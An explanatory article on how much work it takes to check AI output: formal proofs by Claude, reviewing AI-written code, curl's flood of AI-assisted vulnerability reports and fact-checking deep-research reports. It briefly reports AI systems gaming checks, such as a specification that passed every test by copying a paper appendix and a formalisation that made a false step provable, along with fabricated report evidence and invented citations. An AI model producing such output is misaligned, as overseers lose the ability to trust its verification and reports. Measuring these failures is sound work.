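Critics of formal verification object that writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code. If they are right, checking the code can take more work than writing it, because the proof still has to be done.

Some programs are much easier to specify than others. The specification of a sorting program needs only two conditions: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the items in the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would be correct. A complete specification of a word processor would have to cover nearly every case that the code handles. Klein and colleagues estimate that the top-level specification of the seL4 kernel took four person-months, about 15% of the effort of building the kernel. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 took years of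 expert work on specification. The two accounts are consistent if the specification work includes the Haskell prototype, which took about two person-years and from which the team generated a more detailed specification.

Deciding what to specify is also work, and if the choice is wrong, even a valid proof gives the wrong result. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give the example of a queue that several processes share. Before proving anything, somebody has to decide whether the aim is to keep items in order or only to avoid memory errors, and whether the computer can run out of memory.

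Python has no full specification. Its manual covers normal use, and in odd cases the language is in practice whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the copies covered 16% of CPython. Having to spell out every case led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The copies are useful for checking other versions of Python, but they can't show that CPython's own behaviour is what anybody wanted.

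### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, experts had to write most proofs by hand. In July 2025, Category Labs, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks proving one property of a design, that every transaction the system accepts can pay its fees. AI agents were much less useful for such work then. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

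Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a way to avoid the years of expert effort that proofs used to need. The project also avoided most of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and each already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test shows how to call the library and what must not happen. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into claims that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

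Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them, so nobody has to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, gives their total length as about 180 million lines, more than any person could read. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

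The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "does what the specification says". A library that returned wrong answers could still pass. But Claude also proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard. Separately, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython's behaviour. Confidence in that description rested partly on testing. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed with CPython's in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remainder as known edge cases.

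The guarantees hold only for a mathematical model of a computer that has a RISC-V processor, runs one thread at a time and has a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to other code at runtime (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). People still had to judge whether the model was faithful and whether the 239 claims expressed the intended properties. Where Claude had patched a library first, somebody also had to check the patch, because a patch that made the library reject every input would also prevent crashes.

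Extending such proofs to computers in everyday use takes more work. Leip's team at the security firm Zellic and another company, V12, together proved a security property of a complete program on x86. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program, and it does not rule out a crash during startup.

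Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder specification. It proves properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing today's keys doesn't expose past messages. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. At 200 lines an hour, reading the trusted part once would take 130 hours, a small fraction of 20 person-years, though judging whether each definition is right would surely take longer.

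Mistakes in the trusted part are a real risk. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, describes previously unknown gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly.

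Benchmarks suggest that AI systems are better at writing proofs than at writing specifications. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and the projects of autumn 2026 show how much they have improved since. Specifications remain a weak point. Tolmach and Klaus report tests in which AI-written descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the code. When the makers of one of these tests asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used database, its description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, because it essentially reproduced the appendix of a paper on the algorithm that Etcd uses.

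Translating mathematics into formal statements goes wrong in similar ways. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements one agent produced, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another system, given the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45), declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. AI reviewers don't reliably catch such problems. In one study, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Verus.

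## Reviewing the code that AI writes

Few software teams prove anything about their code. Most rely on code review, in which a second programmer reads each proposed change before it goes into the product. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, the author submits the change as a pull request, which is a bundle of edits with a short description. The reviewer approves it, comments on it or sends it back. Unlike a security auditor, who searches a whole program for ways to break in, a code reviewer checks one change for anything that would make the software worse.

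Suppose an online shop charges some customers a penny too much, and a programmer changes the function that rounds prices. The reviewer first has to work out the purpose of the change, including why the old rounding was wrong, and then find every other part of the program that uses the function. If refunds use it too, a correct fix for prices might leave refunds a penny short. Automated tests can catch some of these effects. The reviewer also judges how the change fits with the rest of the program, for instance whether another function already does the same rounding.

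A programmer who writes a fix by hand learns most of what a reviewer needs to know and can explain it in a minute. When an AI agent writes the fix, the person who submits it may know only what they asked for. The reviewer can ask the agent, but then has to check its explanation as well.

*AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) describes a study in which Kaia Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. The number of pull requests had grown, and more authors were submitting code they hadn't read. Developers said that AI review tools made their reviews faster and better, but those who used the tools had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. The tools could still be helping, since the busiest reviewers may be the most likely to try them.

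*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. But 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. The survey had 377 respondents, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

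### What happened at 655 firms

Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) have much better data on how review changes when a firm adopts AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The paper's November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The records include pull requests, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program.

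Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compare changes at adopters with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. If output rose by 50% at the adopters and 10% at the others, the economists would attribute the difference to agents. This assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without agents. They defend this assumption by pointing out that legal and security approval takes far longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just as they started a big project.

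Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the main estimates from the November version:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
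| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Jira issues resolved | +13.7% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Resolved issues are the closest measure here of finished work, because an issue counts as resolved once the code for it is in use. They rose by less than a third as much as lines of code, and the economists call even that rise borderline. In the August version, which covered 718 firms and found smaller effects on code, the economists also checked whether each issue had become a bigger job and found no sign that it had.

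Reviewers have more pull requests to read, and the code in them seems to be worse. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), reviewers in the August version of a study by economists asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. Stricter review rules may explain part of the increase. One engineer told the economists that AI-written code had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

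The flat bug count suggests that reviewers at these firms caught most of the extra mistakes. Woodruff, a software developer, had written that most teams respond to the volume of AI code by approving it unread, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. Woodruff still cautioned that firms paying for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

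Other evidence is less reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their bug counts rose by 9% even though reviews took 91% longer.

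### Who knows the code

Hiring more reviewers may not help much in the short run. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff infers that the number of people who understand each part of a system limits how much a firm can review. A new employee has to learn the code first, and the people best able to teach it already have a queue of pull requests to review.

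AI could make this shortage worse. Engineers have mostly learned code by writing and repairing it, so those who leave the writing to agents may know less of it in a few years. Careful reviewing also teaches people how a system works, but skimming probably doesn't. None of these studies has followed engineers long enough to measure the effect.

AI reviewers don't have to be hired, and 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing. Chen and Stratton simulated how faster review would affect software output. If review continues at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The first scenario looks too pessimistic, because AI systems already find flaws that expert auditors missed. The second requires firms to trust AI with judgments that most of them still leave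 to people.

### From lines written to software released

On GitHub, too, AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers there. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

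The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they multiplied the lines of code a developer produced by about 17. Developers also made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and put out 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for users). Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits from the first two kinds of tool than with the full 180%, though the drop is still large.

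To explain it, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. If we give both inputs equal weight for illustration, this means

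output = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)

When X and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling X while H stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited X raises it to only 1.26. The next stage shrinks this gain further.

The estimate supports the idea that human work limits the gains from AI, but it doesn't separate review from other human work. Human effort in the model also includes testing, polishing and launching a product, and many projects on GitHub have a single developer and no reviewer. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

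### Whether reviewing costs more than writing

Reviewing a single AI-written change can easily take more work than producing it. A developer can request the change in two sentences, and the reviewer may need an hour to understand it. Even so, AI can save a lot of time. If writing the change by hand took four hours and reviewing it took one, an AI that cuts the writing to five minutes and doubles the review time still saves nearly three hours. The developer loses time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take longer than writing the change by hand.

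In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited sixteen experienced open-source developers to work on code they knew well, and randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them 20% faster, according to the blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. The result doesn't show how much of the extra time went into checking. Part of the slowdown was probably because the developers knew the code well enough to write it quickly themselves. The tools of early 2025 were also far weaker than today's, and METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to show how much current tools help. The trial is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask developers whether AI saves them time.

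Longer approval times are weak evidence of greater effort, because a pull request spends much of that time waiting. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week. A change that needed ten minutes of review could therefore wait seven days. Waits also grow faster than workloads. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals, a reviewer who is busy 60% of the time keeps each change waiting for 1.5 times the length of an average review. At 80%, the wait is four times the length of an average review, even though each review takes no more work. Active review time may also be a poor measure of effort if it runs from the first comment to final approval, since the author could spend part of that period making revisions.

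The labour estimates are more useful, although they are percentage changes, not hours. Suppose a firm's engineers spend 100 hours a week on coding and review combined, both before and after adopting agents. If coding fell by 22.7% and review rose by 43.4%, they must have started with about 66 hours of coding and 34 of review, and ended with about 51 and 49. The ratio of review time to coding time would have risen from 0.52 to 0.97, with review still taking slightly less time than coding.

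The same firm would also finish 13.7% more issues. Finishing only as many as before would take about 45 hours of coding and 43 of review. On these assumptions, the firm saves about 12 hours in every 100, and review takes almost as much work as coding does now but much less than the 66 hours coding used to take. This rough calculation leaves out the price of the AI and assumes that total hours stayed the same, which they may not have. The average also mixes AI-written and handwritten code, so for AI-written code alone, review could well take longer than coding. And the hours understate the work of checking if reviewers now approve changes with less confidence than before.

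Some code changes were inverted tasks long before AI. A programmer can take a minute to rewrite the line that decides who may open a medical record, and a reviewer might need a day to trace everything that depends on it. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions and databases should go to an engineer who owns that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Sorting changes by risk saves effort only if somebody can tell which ones are risky, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

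## Sorting real vulnerability reports from false ones

Software teams also have to check vulnerability reports, which describe supposed security holes and often come from people outside the project. Christiano expected real holes to be easy to confirm once someone had pointed them out. Dismissing a false report can take much longer, because the checker has to be confident that no attacker could exploit the supposed flaw.

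One unusually well-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the vulnerability reports it receives. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. A team of seven handled the reports in 2025, of whom only Stenberg worked on curl full time.

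### The cost of a low confirmation rate

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty that paid people $500 to $10,000 for reporting real vulnerabilities (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). The share of reports confirmed as real was above 15% in the early years but fell below 5% in 2025.

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 person-hours at the low end (3 × 0.5) and 12 at the high end (4 × 3). The team has to go through the false reports to find the real ones, so

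cost per real vulnerability = cost per report ÷ confirmation rate

If 5% of reports are real, the team checks 20 reports for each real vulnerability, which takes 30 to 240 person-hours. If 15% are real, it checks about seven, which takes 10 to 80. The times are one maintainer's rough estimate, and the formula treats all reports alike, although some fakes are obvious within minutes. Still, if someone spends one minute getting a chatbot to write a false report, checking it takes 90 to 720 times as much work as producing it.

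Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. By the same estimate, they took 12 to 96 person-hours, while some of his teammates had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

Some false reports took a long time to dismiss because their details were convincing. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included setup instructions and output from a debugger, which is a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg admitted in a conference talk, covered by Brockmeier, that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

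AI probably explains only part of the fall in the confirmation rate. By July 2025 Stenberg had classed about 20% of the year's reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written text, and about 5% as real. The remaining three-quarters were wrong or unimportant for other reasons. He suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent those too, but also that researchers had found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years.

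### After the bounty

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He had tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. He decided against an entry fee, partly because it would deter some people with real findings.

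By April the confirmation rate was back at 15–16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He is probably right about the main cause, although he leaves out the bounty, which had ended only weeks before the improvement. If rewards had been the main reason for the flood of reports, ending them should have reduced the number, but it doubled. The tools had also improved a lot. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), AI models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

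The higher confirmation rate meant the team checked fewer reports for each real vulnerability, but it didn't reduce their work. If 100 reports arrived in some period of 2025 and 5 were real, twice as many reports at a 15% rate would include 30 real ones. The team would have to reject 170 reports instead of 95, and fix 30 vulnerabilities instead of 5. The reports that weren't vulnerabilities had become more useful, though. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug, a mistake worth fixing that doesn't help an attacker.

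### A month off, then reports in public

By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the team would stop accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he judged the break a success and reported that the maintainers had recovered, returned to neglected work and met no emergency. No company bought a support contract to get around the pause, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have heard about it. He could not yet know whether attackers had used the time, and he expected a rush of delayed reports in August, with more duplicates than usual.

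In October about ten reports a day arrived for several days running, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 person-hours each, a week at that pace would take 105 to 840 person-hours. Seven people working full time could not put in 840 hours in a week, so the team must have been spending less time on each report or falling behind.

The team responded by moving most of the work into the open. From 26 October, reporters had to post flaws of low or medium severity on curl's public GitHub page, and only high or critical ones stayed private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that each report takes no less work, but he hopes outsiders will share it by judging reports, checking fixes and spotting related mistakes. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, so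 the policy excludes serious flaws.

People often told Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. In "ignore the slop", a post from that same week, Stenberg replied that most of these reports now describe real problems, and that a vulnerability is equally dangerous whoever or whatever found it. The law doesn't require open-source projects to fix their flaws, but curl's reputation depends on fixing them, and some maintainers sell support that includes secure releases. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Every report in the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, so a rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded them all.

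Ignoring only the minor reports wouldn't work either. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue. If curl refuses to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and another body will issue it. The team has instead been stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

### What strong AI found in curl

In May 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Claude Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. That month, someone with access used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

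Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. The scan is weak evidence for that, because other AI tools had already led to 200–300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer flaws to find. In September, an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner, another of the company's tools, to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023.

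OSS Scanner checks open-source projects that sign up and sends them its findings without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the tool for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. curl joined anyway, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Checking them would take 67.5 person-hours at the lowest estimate of 1.5 person-hours each.

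The team confirmed five of the 45, or 11%, as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% is not quite comparable with the earlier 15%, because the team had raised its threshold for low severity. It also understates the scan's usefulness, since 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified something worth fixing. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but did not reliably separate those that mattered for security from the rest. Stenberg said curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

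The problem also occurs with tools other than Anthropic's. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. That produced 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg's newsletter went out on 12 June 2026.

The security company Aisle also used AI on curl, and over about a year its work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. One audit produced 24 of them. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, has only praise for the company and credits the skilled people who backed up its findings. He doesn't say how many claims Aisle submitted in total, so its confirmation rate can't be compared with OSS Scanner's. But Aisle's engineers put a lot of time into the findings, helped with repairs and wrote several dozen changes to curl's code, whereas OSS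 Scanner left the sorting to curl's maintainers.

### What a working demonstration settles

A report takes much less work to check if it includes a working demonstration, meaning an input or small program that triggers the flaw. The demonstration serves as a certificate because the checker can run it instead of reading the code to work out whether any sequence of events could lead to the supposed problem. It has to run, though, and the HTTP/3 report contained only a made-up record of a demonstration.

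The high-severity flaw let a malicious server interrupt a file upload from curl in a way that left curl using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and possibly take control of the program. The report came with a Docker image, a package containing everything needed to reproduce the problem on another computer, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Preparing a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

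Even a perfect demonstration doesn't show how serious a flaw is. This attack required an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a memory layout that varies between systems. An attempt would most likely just crash the program, so the team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical. Other demonstrations combine curl's many options in ways that no real application is likely to use. Experts can find such cases hard to judge. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was only a bug, according to his newsletter of 18 April 2026.

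A true report creates further work, which isn't strictly checking but is done by the same few people. They have to write the fix, and although AI-written reports often suggest one, it usually needs human work before curl can use it. They also have to find out which versions contain the flaw and write a public advisory. For the high-severity flaw, the team brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities with it, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

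Users are safe only once they install the new version, and curl's maintainers often can't help with that. Staff at a large US power company once asked the maintainers to update an old copy of the curl library on a Windows computer. Another application had installed it, and only that application's makers could safely replace it.

### Project Glasswing, and how typical curl is

In April 2026 Anthropic launched a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use Mythos to find flaws in important software. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives counts for the open-source part of the work and includes findings by other Claude models.

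| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, so the reported flaws are not simply a subset of the candidates the firms reviewed.

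The firms' confirmation rate of 94% and curl's 11% measure different things. The firms count a finding as confirmed if the flaw is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. curl counts only what its own team accepts as a vulnerability. The 94% is probably more comparable to the 91% of OSS Scanner's findings on curl that identified a real problem.

The models also overrate severity on other projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that of the flaws Mythos rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% as that serious. Maintainers are stricter still. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

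Garrity, whose employer sells vulnerability data, also doubts the firms' high confirmation rate, because Anthropic's public ledger then listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also withdraws entries that duplicate known issues or that it has edited and relisted, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But duplicates still take up maintainers' time, and in November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after finding many duplicates among them.

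Curl's flood of false reports in 2025 was worse than most. HackerOne, the company that ran curl's bounty, compared it with other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the other projects' report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly. The surge of better reports in 2026 is much more widespread. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, and people who had seen the trend were more likely to answer.

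curl's code has also had more scrutiny than most, so a scan of an ordinary project would probably turn up more serious flaws. Such a project would have fewer people to deal with them, since the typical open-source project has one maintainer, according to Stenberg. On average, a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Organisations with paid staff can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, and Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the customers' speed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

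## Checking claims and citations in long AI-written reports

A vulnerability report usually makes one main claim, which a working demonstration can settle. A long research report makes a hundred or more, and the reader can't settle any of them by running a demonstration. Deep research agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write up the results, now produce such reports in minutes. Each citation points to a source, but the reader still has to open it, find the right passage and judge whether it supports the sentence.

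### One paragraph, checked in full

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people and AI systems check long AI-written reports. A picture of its annotation software shows part of a report on ways to measure how engaged language students are. According to one paragraph, surveys remain the most common quantitative method, and 37.5% of the studies in a 2021 review used them. The paragraph then describes a 2022 study of 1,509 English learners, in which the questionnaire scored 0.974 out of 1 for internal consistency (how closely answers to related questions agree) and students' emotions about achievement predicted their engagement. The last sentence lists weaknesses of surveys and cites a 2023 study from Vietnam.

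The checker first splits the paragraph into about eight claims. The sentence about the review contains two: that 37.5% of its studies used surveys, and that no other quantitative method was more common. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the checker replaces "these tools" with "surveys of student engagement".

Not every claim needs checking. The claim that surveys are "particularly effective" for capturing students' perceptions is too vague to look up. An expert already knows that people adjust their survey answers to look good, though a newcomer might have to check. The claim that surveys are the most common method matters most, because it is the paragraph's main point.

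The checker then has to find the three sources, some of which may be behind paywalls, and the relevant passage in each. Checking the 37.5% includes finding out whether it is a percentage of all the studies in the review or only the quantitative ones.

Even if the figure is right, it may not support the claim. A method that 37.5% of studies used could still come second, and a 2021 review can't show that surveys remain the most common method years later. The paragraph also says the Vietnamese study found that one-off surveys miss changes over time, but a few lines later the report describes the same source as a survey of 413 students. The remark may be the author's caveat about the study's own method rather than a finding.

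Sources may also disagree. Another review might put the share at 60%, and both figures could be right if the reviews covered different years. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, warns its AI checkers against treating results from different conditions as contradictory. Huang and colleagues found a harder case in medicine. Research from 2011 found that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder did not raise the risk of serious acute heart problems, but a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. Anyone checking the sentence "these drugs are safe for the heart" has to compare what each study measured and for how long.

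A checker may want to know whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is right and what the report has left out. Each question usually takes longer to answer than the one before. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that. CompareDR asks for separate verdicts on whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Separate verdicts are useful because a report can cite the wrong source for a true claim, or accurately cite a paper that is mistaken.

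### How many hours a report takes

The total work is easy to write down:

checking cost = number of claims × average minutes per claim

A single report can contain many claims. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that in August 2025, reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 141.6 statements, while those from other companies' agents averaged between 24 and 53.

Measurements of how long it takes to check a claim are scarce, but prices give a rough idea. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each claim cost about $7.50, or $2.50 per judgement, which is three minutes' work at an assumed rate of $50 an hour. That time covers reading and judging but not searching, because the researchers had already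 collected the web pages. They also left out PDFs, because long documents would have made the work too expensive.

Finding out whether a claim is right takes much longer. In Huang and colleagues' project, experts spent over 400 hours on 944 claims, an average of about 25 minutes each, though some took hours. That time includes several rounds of review, and the researchers favoured claims that were important or likely to be wrong, so a typical claim probably takes less.

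For a report of 150 claims, these times give:

| What the checker wants to know | Minutes per claim | Hours for 150 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 0.5 (illustrative) | 1.25 |
| Does it support the claim? | 3 (estimated from Niwa and colleagues' costs) | 7.5 |
| Is the claim right? | 25 (Huang and colleagues) | 62.5 |
| What is missing? | depends on the topic, not the number of claims | unknown |

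If an agent writes the report in 15 minutes, checking whether the sources support its claims takes 30 times as long as writing it, and checking whether every claim is right takes 250 times as long. If a person had spent 40 hours writing it, the ratios would be about 0.2 and 1.6. For a report written by a person, checking the citations is therefore much less work than writing it, but a full expert check may not be.

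A reader can cut the total checking time in several ways. In Niwa and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were supplementary. A reader who spends 25 minutes on each claim in that quarter and three minutes on each of the others needs about 21 hours. Claims also often share a source. GPT-5's reports listed about 18 sources each, and a reader who has read a source for one claim can judge the next claim that cites it faster. Checking a random sample saves more time but leaves the other claims unchecked.

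*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, a medical study, timed the checking of chatbot answers to background questions from published reviews. The chatbots answered within seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking their answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. If the chatbots needed 30 seconds in total per review, checking took 20 to 120 times as long.

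### Sources that don't exist

A computer can do much of the work of finding dead links. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) wrote an 83-line program that requests each cited page and, if it is missing, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link with no archived copy probably never worked. They tested ten AI systems from 2025 this way and found that 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% had probably never existed. They call the second range conservative, but the archive has gaps, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

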